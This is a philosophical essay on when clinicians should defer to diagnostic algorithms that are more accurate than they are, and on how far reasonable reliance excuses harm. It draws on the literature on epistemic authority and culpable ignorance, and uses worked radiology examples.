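In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends a stricter kind of deference, which philosophers call preemptionism. On her account, an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the matter and is "not simply added to them". I should defer in this way if I judge conscientiously that the resulting beliefs will survive my own reflection better than beliefs I form by myself.

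The usual argument for deferring fully, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* applies to algorithms, is that deferring only partly makes a person less accurate. Suppose that, in the 10,000 cases, the radiologist gives her own view some weight by overriding the algorithm in a fifth of their disagreements, but picks those cases no better than at random. Of her 370 overrides, 85 are right and 285 are wrong, so total mistakes rise from 500 to 700.

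On the rival "total evidence" account, an authority's opinion is one more piece of evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* defends this account and raises three main objections to letting an algorithm's output replace a user's own reasons. First, the output may not reflect everything the user knows, and the algorithm's general success may lead her to assume that it does. Second, dependence on an algorithm can become self-reinforcing, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn her when something is wrong. Third, many algorithms give no reasons for their outputs, so a doctor who sets aside her own reasons is left with none.

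But under this rival view, users should still defer by default to an algorithm that has proved reliable. They have grounds not to defer if the question lies outside the area where the algorithm has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have independent reasons that the algorithm probably didn't take into account. Its proponents also expect few current systems to qualify as authorities, though narrow, well-tested tools for reading medical images come close.

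Preemptionists allow exceptions too. Jäger (2022), in a survey also called *Epistemic Authority*, repeats Zagzebski's example of a previously sensible doctor whom you should stop treating as an authority when she tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. Jäger adds that the gap in accuracy has to be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Jennifer Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) concludes that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

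For the radiologist, the choice between these views matters less than where her reasons come from. Her reading of the image is evidence, but the 77% already reflects her disagreement, so she would be counting that reading twice if she also used it to override the algorithm. To justify an override, she needs more, such as good evidence that she is unusually reliable on this kind of scan, or information from another source.

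A second radiologist could be such a source. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel, whose proposal Pozzi and colleagues discuss, would require another doctor's opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. Suppose a second radiologist, also right 85% of the time and with independent errors, reads the 1,850 disputed scans. When he agrees with the first radiologist, they are right about 63% of the time, so their shared answer is more likely to be right than the algorithm's. Siding with the majority would reduce total mistakes from 500 to about 350. The real gain would probably be smaller, since people with similar training tend to miss similar things. A second opinion on disputed scans also wouldn't catch mistakes that the first radiologist and the algorithm both make.

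### When the professional knows something the algorithm doesn't

The best-known exception to following an accurate formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in the 1950s that statistical formulas often predict at least as well as clinicians do. In his example, a formula reliably predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should stop relying on the formula.

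The broken-leg example is convincing because the injury is certain, makes a cinema trip very unlikely, and isn't accounted for in the formula. A vague feeling that this patient is different has none of these advantages. Professionals who are free to make exceptions can easily find too many, and end up like the radiologist who overrode the algorithm at random.

Elga describes how to use private information without ignoring an adviser's opinion. Suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, and the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%. Elga calls this treating her as a "guru", which means trusting her judgment while correcting for a gap in her information.

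The lump that a patient mentions to the radiologist is a gap of this kind. If the algorithm only takes images, the radiologist can't give it the new fact and ask for another answer, so she has to estimate the effect herself. At the screening clinic, a woman has about a 0.3% chance of cancer when only the radiologist suspects it. If lumps like hers are ten times as common among women with cancer as among those without, her chance rises to about 3%. That is roughly the same as when only the algorithm flags a scan. If a lone flag is a good enough reason to call a patient back, so is the lump. (This assumes that the lump hadn't already made the radiologist more suspicious of the image, since she would then be counting it twice.)

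An algorithm may also appear more accurate partly because professionals were tested without information they normally have. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch describe a 2018 study in which a system that read retinal scans had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. They acknowledge that the differences shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use patient histories and notes. A test that withholds these can show that the algorithm is better at reading scans, but not that it is better than a doctor who knows her patient.

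### Does the argument work for real medical decisions?

Bjerring and Busch come close to the four-step argument. They hold that, other things being equal, a practitioner should align her verdicts with a system that is more accurate, more reliable and more knowledgeable than she is. A general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's reading, and they think the specialist should defer to a superior AI system in the same way. But they assume that such systems will eventually exist, and don't claim that current ones qualify. They also accept that other considerations could override the obligation, such as the patient's values or practical know-how that nobody can build into an AI system. Their main conclusion is that a doctor who follows an opaque system can't explain its reasoning to the patient, which makes it harder for the two of them to decide together.

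Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They tentatively suggest that the dermatologist could reasonably defer, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. This is a weaker reason than a record of superior accuracy. The algorithm may also have learned the experts' shared mistakes, and similar confidence only indicates similar reliability if both are well calibrated.

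Pozzi and colleagues think that both pairs of philosophers move too quickly from an algorithm's performance to the conclusion that doctors should defer to it. One of their objections is that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. That is a good reason to check the second step of the argument for each system and task, but it doesn't show that a doctor should trust her own judgment over the algorithm's when the algorithm really is more accurate.

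Their other main objection is that treatment decisions depend on more than accuracy. In their example, a 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Untreated embolisms can be fatal, but very small ones may not need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily. Clinical guidelines don't settle whether to treat them. An imaginary system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced Dr. Parker would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worries about bleeding because of bad experiences with blood thinners.

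Dr. Parker has information that PE-TER may lack, including how the patient looks and what the patient is afraid of. To that extent this is another broken-leg case, and a system with more information might recommend what she does. But Pozzi and colleagues point out that the two could agree on all the evidence and still differ on what to do, because PE-TER's recommendation guards against the clot while Dr. Parker's guards against bleeding. Besides following or overriding PE-TER, she could compromise by giving a short course of blood thinners, which she wouldn't have considered without its advice.

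The example only partly tests deference to a superior algorithm, though, because Pozzi and colleagues stipulate that PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians. Dr. Parker therefore has no general reason to prefer its judgment to her own. Suppose instead that PE-TER were clearly better at predicting both clots and bleeding, and that it predicted the full dose would lower this patient's risk of a dangerous clot by two percentage points and raise the risk of a major bleed by three. Dr. Parker should accept those figures unless she had relevant information that PE-TER lacked. But she couldn't determine from them alone whether the lower clot risk was worth the higher bleeding risk for a patient who has bled before and dreads bleeding again.

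Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue more generally, in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, that doctors should treat medical AI as a useful tool and not as an authority, because medicine looks for causes while machine learning finds correlations. They consider the ethicist Alex John London's reply that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. They answer that medicine at least tries to fill such gaps, for example with randomised trials.

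The lithium example conflates two kinds of causal knowledge, knowing how a treatment works and knowing that it works. Doctors may not know how lithium works, but they need to know only that it does to prescribe it, and a trial can show them that. A radiologist needs even less to tell whether a patch on a scan is cancer, because a reliable sign of cancer is enough even if no one can explain the connection. Holm (2023) disagrees, and argues that clinicians who use an opaque system need an explanation of its output even if the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. An explanation could help a radiologist spot a mistake. But if a well-tested algorithm makes fewer mistakes than she does, ignoring it until someone can explain it would leave more of her patients with the wrong diagnosis.

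Correlations are much less reliable for choosing treatments than for predicting outcomes. PE-TER relies on how similar patients in its data fared. If doctors had mostly given full doses to the sturdier patients, the full dose would look safer than it is. So an algorithm could predict very accurately how patients fare under their usual care and still be wrong about what would happen if a doctor changed that care.

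The argument for deference therefore works best for diagnosis, when the question is narrow and later tests can show which answer was right. A radiologist using an algorithm that is more accurate than she is should normally adopt its estimate of the risk, unless she has relevant information that it lacks or good evidence that she does better on this kind of scan. Kerasidou and Kerasidou note that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has already gone further, approving a skin cancer detection system that can also work autonomously.

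Even in diagnosis, a doctor has to decide what to do about the risk. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while an AI system flags a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. The doctor could be right that the gut is the more likely cause and still be wrong to send the patient home, because even a modest chance of a heart attack might justify a night in hospital.

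A doctor choosing a treatment can have good reason to defer to an algorithm's predictions, provided its developers have shown that it predicts the effects of treatments. She has much less reason to defer to its recommendation, because a recommendation such as "full-dose anticoagulation" combines those predictions with someone's view of how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. Dr. Parker can't separate the two unless the system also reports the risks. If it does, she can accept its figures and work out with the patient which risk to take.

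## Does reasonable reliance excuse the harm that follows?

In the first mammogram case, the radiologist missed a cancer because she followed an algorithm more accurate than she is, which rated the scan normal. Someone could agree that following it was sensible and still blame her for the delay in the patient's treatment, since she had noticed the suspicious patch and let it go. To show that she deserves less blame, we need an argument for why making the better choice reduces her fault for the harm that followed.

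### From a reasonable decision to less blame

Such an argument can start from the principle that a person deserves blame for a harm only if she was at fault, either when she acted or in something earlier that led to the act. She isn't at fault for a decision that was reasonable given what she knew, or for not knowing something she couldn't reasonably have been expected to find out. So if the radiologist was reasonable to follow the algorithm, and wasn't at fault for not knowing that it was wrong about this scan, she doesn't deserve blame for the missed cancer. If she only partly meets these conditions, she deserves some blame, but less than a colleague who doesn't meet them at all.

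The principle about fault is hard to reject. People tend to blame a speeding driver more if a child happens to be in the road, but there bad luck adds to the blame of someone already careless. The example gives us no reason to blame someone who took all the care she should have.

Hindsight makes it easy to doubt that the radiologist's decision was reasonable. At the screening clinic in the earlier example, only the radiologist suspects cancer in 1,415 of 10,000 cases, and about 4 of these women have it. If she follows the algorithm every time, she will miss those four cancers. To catch them she would have to call back all 1,415 women, more than 300 for each cancer she found. If it was reasonable to clear the other 1,411, it was also reasonable to clear these 4, because nothing she could see distinguished them. She can't have been careful 1,411 times and careless 4 times while doing the same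 thing for the same reasons. (This assumes that a 0.3% risk is low enough to send a woman home. If it isn't, she was wrong to clear any of them.)

We already judge doctors in roughly this way. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, give the example of a patient who dies because a cancer did not respond to treatment. The doctor's moral responsibility for the death depends on whether the treatment was justified, given what she knew about its chances. They apply the same test to AI, arguing that we can judge whether it was reasonable to rely on a learning system even if no human could have known exactly what it would do. Some philosophers think this unpredictability creates a "responsibility gap", but Sparrow and Hatherley reply that a gap would open only if the machine were itself some kind of agent. When a sufficiently reliable AI fails unexpectedly, perhaps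 nobody did anything wrong, just as nobody need be at fault when a drug causes an allergic reaction that no one could reasonably have anticipated.

The comparison is a little too generous to the radiologist, because she knew that the algorithm misses some cancers, while the doctor couldn't have foreseen the allergy. A known side effect is a closer match. Suppose an antibiotic causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in several thousand, and a doctor prescribes it because it is the best treatment for a serious infection. The doctor isn't to blame if her patient has the reaction, provided she asked about allergies first. If the patient had mentioned a rash after an earlier dose, she should have taken that into account. The radiologist's own suspicion was a warning too, but the 0.3% figure already reflects it. Sparrow and Hatherley add that doctors should consider how unpredictable an AI is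 when they decide whether to defer to it, just as they should when prescribing a drug.

People who act on a false output can break a norm of practical reasoning without being at fault. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) argue in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* that when users can't independently check a system and it is wrong, they make bad decisions and violate "the norm of practical reasoning". On a common version of that norm, you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it, and nobody can know that a scan is normal when it shows cancer. But someone who misses a train because the station clock was slow also breaks this norm, and they are not at fault.

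The radiologist may not even have broken it. She could have reasoned from the claim that patients like this one have about a 0.3% risk of cancer, rather than from "this scan is normal", and that claim remains true even though this patient turned out to have cancer. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest giving users "defeaters", such as information that a system is unreliable in a specific case. A radiologist who ignored such a warning would have much less of an excuse.

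### When is ignorance an excuse?

The argument also requires that the radiologist wasn't to blame for their ignorance, unlike a man who starts a treadmill because he never read the warning above the button. Habli and colleagues trace this condition to Aristotle, and Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* applies it to doctors who use algorithms.

A doctor who uses an algorithm can be ignorant of much more than whether its output is correct. Mishra's list includes how accurate the system is in the case at hand, how its reliability compares with the doctor's, and how much weight its answer should therefore get. Even a doctor who has never thought about these questions acts as if she had answered them. If she keeps her own diagnosis because the system's doesn't convince her, she is assuming that her judgment is good enough to override it, and if she accepts the system's diagnosis without thinking,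 she is assuming that her judgment isn't. She can also be ignorant of her alternatives, for example if she wrongly believes that hospital policy forbids her to override the system.

Mishra's main example is a system that diagnoses childhood diseases. Suppose a doctor uses it without realising that the patient is too old for it, and a wrong diagnosis leads him to give a harmful treatment. Mishra borrows the philosopher Holly Smith's terms and calls the treatment the "unwitting act". The "benighting act" is the earlier act that left the doctor ignorant, such as skipping a training session on the system's limits. According to Mishra, philosophers largely agree that the doctor is to blame for the unwitting act only if he is to blame for the benighting one.

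They disagree about when he is to blame for the benighting act. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen would apply the same test again. If the doctor skipped the session because he sincerely thought it would be useless, he was ignorant of its importance, and we have to ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance too. We keep asking until we reach something he did while knowing it was wrong, such as skipping a session he knew his patients' safety depended on. Zimmerman thinks this kind of knowing wrongdoing is uncommon, so people are blameworthy much less often than we assume. Rosen worries that we often can't tell whether it has happened.

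If Zimmerman and Rosen are right, many doctors who blindly follow an algorithm have an excuse, but so do many who override one, because an overconfident doctor usually sincerely believes she is right. Their argument reduces blame for both groups, so it doesn't make following an algorithm more excusable than overriding it.

William FitzPatrick holds that people can be blameworthy without knowingly doing wrong, if their ignorance comes from vices such as overconfidence, dismissiveness, laziness or incuriosity. Mishra thinks this applies even to a doctor who doesn't realise he is exercising these vices. A doctor may wrongly follow an algorithm because he is too lazy to question it, or wrongly ignore one because he is too dismissive to take it seriously.

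Mishra leans towards a more practical test, which is whether the doctor could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose a hospital has taught its doctors what they need to know about a system, including how to respond when they disagree with it. A doctor who still gets this wrong and injures a patient is culpably ignorant, and we don't need to find an earlier moment when he knowingly did wrong.

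Without such teaching, the doctor has a better excuse. Mishra argues that a person is less to blame for ignorance that she lacks the skill to correct, though perhaps not for ignorance that would merely take a lot of effort to correct. Working out how much weight to give an algorithm takes skills that doctors don't normally learn, so a doctor who misjudges it may be less to blame than one who makes an equally serious but purely medical mistake. This seems right, but it doesn't excuse the hospital, which could have asked someone with those skills.

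Mishra also raises a puzzle about overriding an algorithm. A doctor disagrees with the system for childhood diseases, which is about as accurate as he is. He sticks to his own diagnosis without much thought, as if that were the obvious thing to do, but he is wrong and the patient suffers. Philosophers disagree about whether to stand firm against an equally good judge, and some who favour doing so appeal to the same intuition about trusting yourself that the doctor had. His belief may be unjustified because he formed it hastily, or justified because experts defend it on the same basis. Mishra leaves the puzzle open. It is less troubling when the algorithm is clearly more accurate than the doctor, because an intuition about disagreeing with an equal is a poor reason to reject a better judge's diagnosis.

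### Does dependence take away responsibility?

Some philosophers offer a more radical defence of people who follow automated systems. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, Jeroen van den Hoven warns that people may come to depend on computers so heavily that they can't think for themselves about what is right or account to others for what they have done. In 1998 he called this condition "epistemic enslavement". *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) sets out and criticises van den Hoven's argument.

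The argument builds on John Hardwig's idea of epistemic dependence. You depend on an expert in this sense if you have good reason to think that she has good reason for a claim, but can't assess the claim yourself. Most of us depend on physicists in this way for the theory of relativity. Van den Hoven's users, typically pilots and air traffic controllers, depend on a computer system. They can't keep track of what the system is doing, including any errors it makes, and they have to decide quickly without outside help. So they can't test the system by questioning it, as they might a human expert.

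Van den Hoven argues that such a user doesn't know the grounds for what she accepts as true, so she can't decide for herself what to do or fully justify it to others. Because these abilities are part of moral autonomy, he concludes that she isn't morally responsible for a disaster she causes by acting on the system's error. This goes further than excusing her reliance on the system. An excuse would leave her a responsible agent, but on his account she has lost some of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

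Rooksby replies that this kind of dependence is very common. She can't check the work of her mechanic or the makers of her power tools, and people often have to act quickly on expert work they can't assess. If such dependence removed responsibility, we would be responsible for far less than we ordinarily think.

She also denies that the system forces anyone to believe it. Following L. Jonathan Cohen, she distinguishes believing something (feeling that it is true) from accepting it (deciding to reason and act as if it is true). An air traffic controller who has seen a plane heading for a runway may not believe the system's report that the runway is clear, but may still accept it because the system is generally far more reliable than the controller.

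This distinction fits the radiologist well, since she can still suspect the patch while she clears the patient. The controller is a less convincing example of reasonable reliance, because a plane in plain view should make her doubt the system, and delaying a landing is far less serious than a collision.

Even users who have to accept a system's information often have a choice about what to do with it. Rooksby discusses French police officers who shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer wrongly listed as stolen. The computer record included no instructions on how to respond, and Rooksby assumes the officers could have done something less deadly. She concludes that they were answerable for how they used the information, even if they weren't responsible for believing it.

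Relying on a mistaken output can excuse an act only if the act would have been acceptable had the output been correct. Shooting the driver would presumably have been wrong even if the driver had stolen the car, so the computer's error doesn't excuse it. But clearing the patient would have been right if the scan had been normal, so the radiologist's reliance on the algorithm could excuse her.

Rooksby also relies on Ronald Milo's account of when ignorance is a valid excuse. Milo requires that the person couldn't have avoided the act, given her ignorance, and that nobody could reasonably have expected her to avoid the ignorance. The first requirement seems too strict as a condition for escaping blame. Even without knowing about the cancer, the radiologist could have called the patient back for another test. If that defeated her excuse, hardly any doctor who took a reasonable risk would have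 one. Rooksby leaves open whether people who are answerable for such disasters are also to blame.

On her view, users whose reliance on a system leads to disaster can argue that deferring to it was rational, but not that they had no choice. The difference matters because having no choice would excuse them equally whether the system was good or worthless. The radiologist can defend following the algorithm as rational only if she had reasons to trust it.

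More recently, van den Hoven and his colleagues have argued that dependence can create a duty to comply. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, start from the idea that AI systems arguably give doctors the most advanced technological support, so doctors have a moral reason to follow them unless they have solid independent grounds not to. But a doctor in an intensive care unit where an AI system predicts which patients are at risk of circulatory failure often can't look for such grounds, because the system is opaque and she has to act at once. If she overrides it, she takes a moral risk that she can't justify "then and there". Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, define harmful epistemic dependence as a situation where being unable to assess an output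 on the spot implies a moral obligation to comply with it.

If the doctor has this obligation, she has more than an excuse for following the system, because she ought to have followed it. Overriding it would breach her duty, which would support the view that overriding deserves more blame. However, Pozzi and van den Hoven also say that doctors in this position have very little space to take genuine moral responsibility. That doesn't follow from the obligation, because a person can be obliged to do something only if she can choose to do it. Giving adrenaline may be the only defensible option for a doctor treating a patient in anaphylactic shock, but she is still responsible for giving it.

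A doctor's inability to check a recommendation also isn't enough to oblige her to follow it. If she can't tell whether it is right, she can't justify following it on the spot either, unless she already has reason to think the system does better than she would. Even the most advanced system available may be less accurate than an experienced doctor. So any duty to comply in an emergency has to come from what she learned about the system beforehand.

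Working conditions can still affect how much blame she deserves. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, warn that relying on AI under uncertainty and time limits can reduce clinicians' control over the final decision and leave them less able to justify it to patients. They also point out that managers share this control because they decide whether and how doctors use the system. If a manager gives a radiologist 20 seconds per scan and she misses something a longer look would have revealed, much of the fault is the manager's. She may still be partly at fault if, as van den Hoven thinks, users have their own duty to secure conditions in which they can work safely.

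### Four radiologists

Reasonable reliance can excuse a professional who follows an algorithm, but this alone doesn't show that following it deserves less blame than overriding it. To test that, we can vary whether a radiologist follows the algorithm and, separately, whether she has good grounds for her choice. In all four cases below, the algorithm is in fact more accurate than the radiologist, and she clears a patient who has cancer.

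| | Good grounds | No good grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows | Anna suspects a patch, but the algorithm rates the scan normal. She knows from tests at her hospital that it does better than she does on scans like this one. | Beth suspects a patch, but the algorithm rates the scan normal and she accepts this. She has no idea how accurate it is. |
| Overrides | Carla sees that the algorithm has flagged a scar from an old operation, which looks the same on scans going back six years. The algorithm had only the latest scan. | Dana thinks the patch that the algorithm flagged looks harmless. She knows how accurate the algorithm is, but has always trusted her own eyes. |

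Anna has the excuse the argument describes. Carla has it too, because she had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. At the screening clinic, a woman has about a 3% chance of cancer when only the algorithm flags her scan. Suppose unchanged scars like this one are ten times as common among false alarms as among cancers. Carla's patient then has about a 0.3% chance of cancer, the same as Anna's patient. Both radiologists took the same small risk for good reasons, so it would be arbitrary to blame Carla more for disagreeing with the algorithm.

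Given what Carla knew, clearing the patient was as reasonable for her as it was for Anna. Yet even some defenders of deference describe a doctor like Carla grudgingly. As Pozzi and colleagues point out in their article on clinician-AI disagreement, Bjerring and Busch suggest that medical know-how may help explain how a practitioner can "be excused" from following a superior AI. This wording makes overriding the AI sound like breaking a rule and needing forgiveness.

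Beth did exactly what Anna did, but she was lucky that the algorithm was any good, because she would have cleared the patient just as readily if it had been worthless. In one of Mishra's examples, a passer-by sees someone coughing and struggling to breathe, slaps him hard on the back because that seems the obvious way to help, and makes things worse. Mishra argues that even if some doctors would have done the same, this doesn't excuse the passer-by, who lacked their reasons. We might be more forgiving than Mishra of a stranger trying to help in an emergency, but Beth is a professional who could have asked about the software before she used it.

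Beth may also be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without giving due weight to contrary evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) propose building friction into decision-support systems to encourage more critical trust. Slowing Beth down in this way might prompt her to ask why she trusts the algorithm, but it wouldn't give her a reason to trust it.

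It is less clear what Beth is to blame for. If she had looked up the algorithm's record, she would have found good grounds for following it and could reasonably have cleared the patient anyway. So her carelessness probably made no difference to this patient. She is like a driver who never has his brakes checked and hits a child who runs into the road, even though the brakes were working perfectly. He is to blame for neglecting his brakes, but not for the child's injuries.

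Dana's carelessness did make a difference. If she had given the flag proper weight, she would have called the patient back, and another test would probably have found the cancer. So when an algorithm is reliable, carelessly overriding it is more likely to harm a patient than carelessly following it. This difference between Beth and Dana depends on the algorithm being good, which Beth had no grounds to assume. If it had been poor, finding that out might have led Beth to call the patient back, and she would be in much the same position as Dana.

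The excuse therefore depends on a professional's grounds, not on whether she complied. Anna can be right to feel less guilty than Dana, but she has no reason to feel less guilty than Carla. The same is true outside medicine. Pozzi and colleagues mention an accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, that seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system. We would need to know what that person had reason to believe at the time to judge how much blame they deserved.

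Many professionals are somewhere between Anna and Beth. A radiologist may never have seen test results for the software but know that specialists at her hospital evaluated and recommended it. This is the kind of second-hand evidence Hardwig had in mind, and it can give her good grounds for relying on the software if she has reason to trust the specialists. If she knows only that her colleagues use it without complaint, she has weaker grounds for relying on it and therefore a weaker excuse for any harm that follows.

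It is also easier to have good grounds for following a reliable algorithm than for overriding it. Anna needed to learn about the algorithm only once, and what she learned applies to most of the scans she reads, whereas Carla needed a specific fact about her patient. In the earlier example, where the algorithm is right in 77% of disagreements, a radiologist can't justify an override just by saying that she sees the scan differently. We might therefore expect overriders to lack an excuse more often than followers do, and it makes sense for a hospital to ask overriders for their reasons. But that expectation is only a starting point for judging someone whose reasons we haven't heard. Carla overrode the algorithm and could explain why she cleared her patient, while Beth could say only that she had followed it.

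## In what sense do professionals stay fully responsible?

Anna followed an algorithm that she knew read such scans better than she did, so she has a good excuse for missing the cancer. Many people would still call her fully responsible. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 academic articles and reports that most authors expect doctors to remain responsible for the consequences of their actions, even if AI takes over many of their tasks. The articles gave few reasons for this, including the wish for control and autonomy that the Ghent physicians expressed and the worry that medicine would be less enjoyable without responsibility. None of these reasons shows that a doctor deserves blame when an algorithm misleads her.

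The full-responsibility view has better arguments, based on the doctor's role, a machine's inability to be responsible for anything, the patient's claim to an explanation, and the decisions that a recommendation leaves open. But if "fully responsible" means equally to blame for every bad outcome, these arguments have to show that Anna is as blameworthy as Dana, who had always trusted her own eyes and so ignored a flag from an algorithm she knew was accurate.

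### What the patient entrusts to the doctor

*Hart on Responsibility* lists four senses of "responsible" taken from Hart, the first of which is role responsibility. Hart holds that people whose position gives them duties to look after others, or to further an organisation's aims, are responsible for carrying out those duties.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) explains where a doctor's duties come from by drawing on the medical ethicists Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who thought that medicine has its own internal morality. Illness makes people depend on someone with more knowledge and skill, and doctors respond with what Pellegrino called an "act of profession", a public commitment to use their knowledge for the good of the sick. A radiologist has made this commitment before she opens her first scan, and it still applies when she uses software.

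A better tool can add to Anna's duties. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that once there is evidence that a tool reduces errors, a doctor who refuses to use it without good reason fails in her professional responsibility. They add that the doctor has a duty to consult the tool, not to defer to it. Anna can meet both demands, because she considered both the algorithm's reading and her own and concluded that the algorithm's was more likely to be right.

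The argument from role therefore shows that a doctor's duties don't shrink when she follows an algorithm. But she can have a duty without having failed in it. The captain in Hart's story is responsible for his passengers' safety from the moment he takes command, but he is to blame for losing the ship because he was drunk. A sober captain who lost his ship in an exceptional storm would have had the same duties and might have fulfilled them all. Porter and colleagues accordingly treat role responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame in a system that assigns duties properly. Gardner (2008) points out in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that an insurer can even be responsible for paying for storm damage when nobody has done anything wrong.

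Some roles seem to carry a stricter kind of responsibility. In *Role Responsibility* (2016), the legal scholar Peter Cane argues that responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power rather than the office-holder's mental capacities. A government minister, for example, may have to answer for a mistake by an official she has never met. One could say the same of a radiologist, who has authority over the report and so takes responsibility for everything in it.

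But we still distinguish a minister who ignored warnings from one who couldn't have known about the mistake. Both may have to resign, but only the first deserves blame. The comparison also works less well for a radiologist, who usually can't redesign or replace the algorithm. If responsibility comes with power, much of it belongs to the hospital that chose the algorithm and the company that built it.

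A professional's role can make it wrong to follow even a very accurate algorithm. Suppose a patient asks for an independent second opinion because the first hospital relied on a particular algorithm. A radiologist who defers to the same algorithm hasn't given her what she asked for. If a judge's role requires him to weigh the evidence himself, he neglects his duty by adopting a risk score without examining it, even if the score predicts reoffending better than he does. Both professionals had committed to using their own judgment. By contrast, a woman who attends a screening clinic mainly wants it to find any cancer she has, and Anna's reliance on the algorithm served that aim.

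### Can responsibility pass to a machine?

According to the argument from agency, a doctor can't hand her responsibility to an algorithm because an algorithm can't have any. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe three responsibilities that only a person can bear. A doctor has an epistemic responsibility for how she applies what she knows to a particular patient. Her relational responsibility is to respond to the patient as someone who is suffering. Her phronetic responsibility, named after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, includes recognising when to depart from a standard protocol.

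Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that moral agents need self-awareness as well as autonomy, because they must be able to recognise a decision as their own. People can suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous AI system to prevent further harm, but punishing it would send no message to anyone.

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing trust from reliance. Stan, a burglar, relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine every Monday but doesn't trust her to. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years, and his trust obliges her to try to help him. We can rely on an AI system as we rely on the sun to rise, but it has no obligations to us. Hatherley accepts that doctors would have to defer to AI systems that surpassed them, and worries that patients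 would then depend on something they can't trust.

Philosophers disagree about whether machines could ever be moral agents, and Sparrow and Hatherley don't rule it out for the future. But an algorithm that only rates mammograms is a poor candidate, so we can accept that it deserves no blame. It doesn't follow that all the blame stays with the radiologist. That would follow only if every bad outcome came with a fixed amount of blame and she were the only person who could deserve it, and both assumptions are false.

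Many people can contribute to an algorithm's mistake. Verdicchio and Perin describe a system that looks for malformations in the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Besides the doctor, the system depends on the companies that supplied the scanner and the image-processing software, the technicians who manage a reference atlas of the brain, and the hospitals and research centres that supplied its data. It also depends on the researchers who chose a geometric model and the programmers who built the classifier. If the programmers carelessly mixed up healthy and diseased brains, they are to blame for the resulting misdiagnoses, and a doctor who couldn't have known is not.

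Sparrow and Hatherley divide the duties similarly. The designer is responsible for how the AI performs, the doctor and hospital usually share responsibility for using it, and the doctor is responsible for acting on its output. The American Medical Association has also proposed sharing responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians, according to *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026).

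Overlooking the other parties can be seriously unfair. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and deserved some blame, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a wider system. The mock jurors may have put the AI's user in the same position when they shifted blame from the AI to the user after researchers told them that an AI can't be at fault.

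However, a person isn't less to blame just because others are also to blame. If two people plan a poisoning together, each can be fully to blame for the death. So a fault by the developer doesn't automatically excuse the doctor. Beth, who followed the algorithm without knowing how accurate it was, can't defend her carelessness by pointing out that the programmers were careless too. Having reasonably relied on others to do their jobs does reduce a doctor's blame.

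There may also be nobody to blame when a reliable AI fails unexpectedly, as Sparrow and Hatherley allow. Porter and colleagues disagree, arguing that unless responsibility can "simply evaporate", it must trace back to the people and institutions involved. But they also hold that people are blameworthy only if they fell short of some duty or standard, and perhaps nobody did if the developer tested the algorithm thoroughly, the hospital checked it on its own patients, and Anna used it as she should. The patient would still be owed an explanation, prompt treatment and perhaps compensation, whether or not anyone was to blame.

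Verdicchio and Perin don't conclude from the argument about agency that the doctor is always to blame. In their main case, a doctor, much like Anna, misses a cancer because an imaging system failed to detect it. They propose extending to AI a "principle of confidence" that already applies to drivers and surgical teams. A driver may assume that others will follow the rules of the road unless there are clear signs that one of them won't. Similarly, a doctor could rely on an AI diagnosis and would normally not be responsible for the harm if it was wrong. Exceptions would include using the system for a purpose it wasn't certified for, or having concrete and serious doubts about its reliability.

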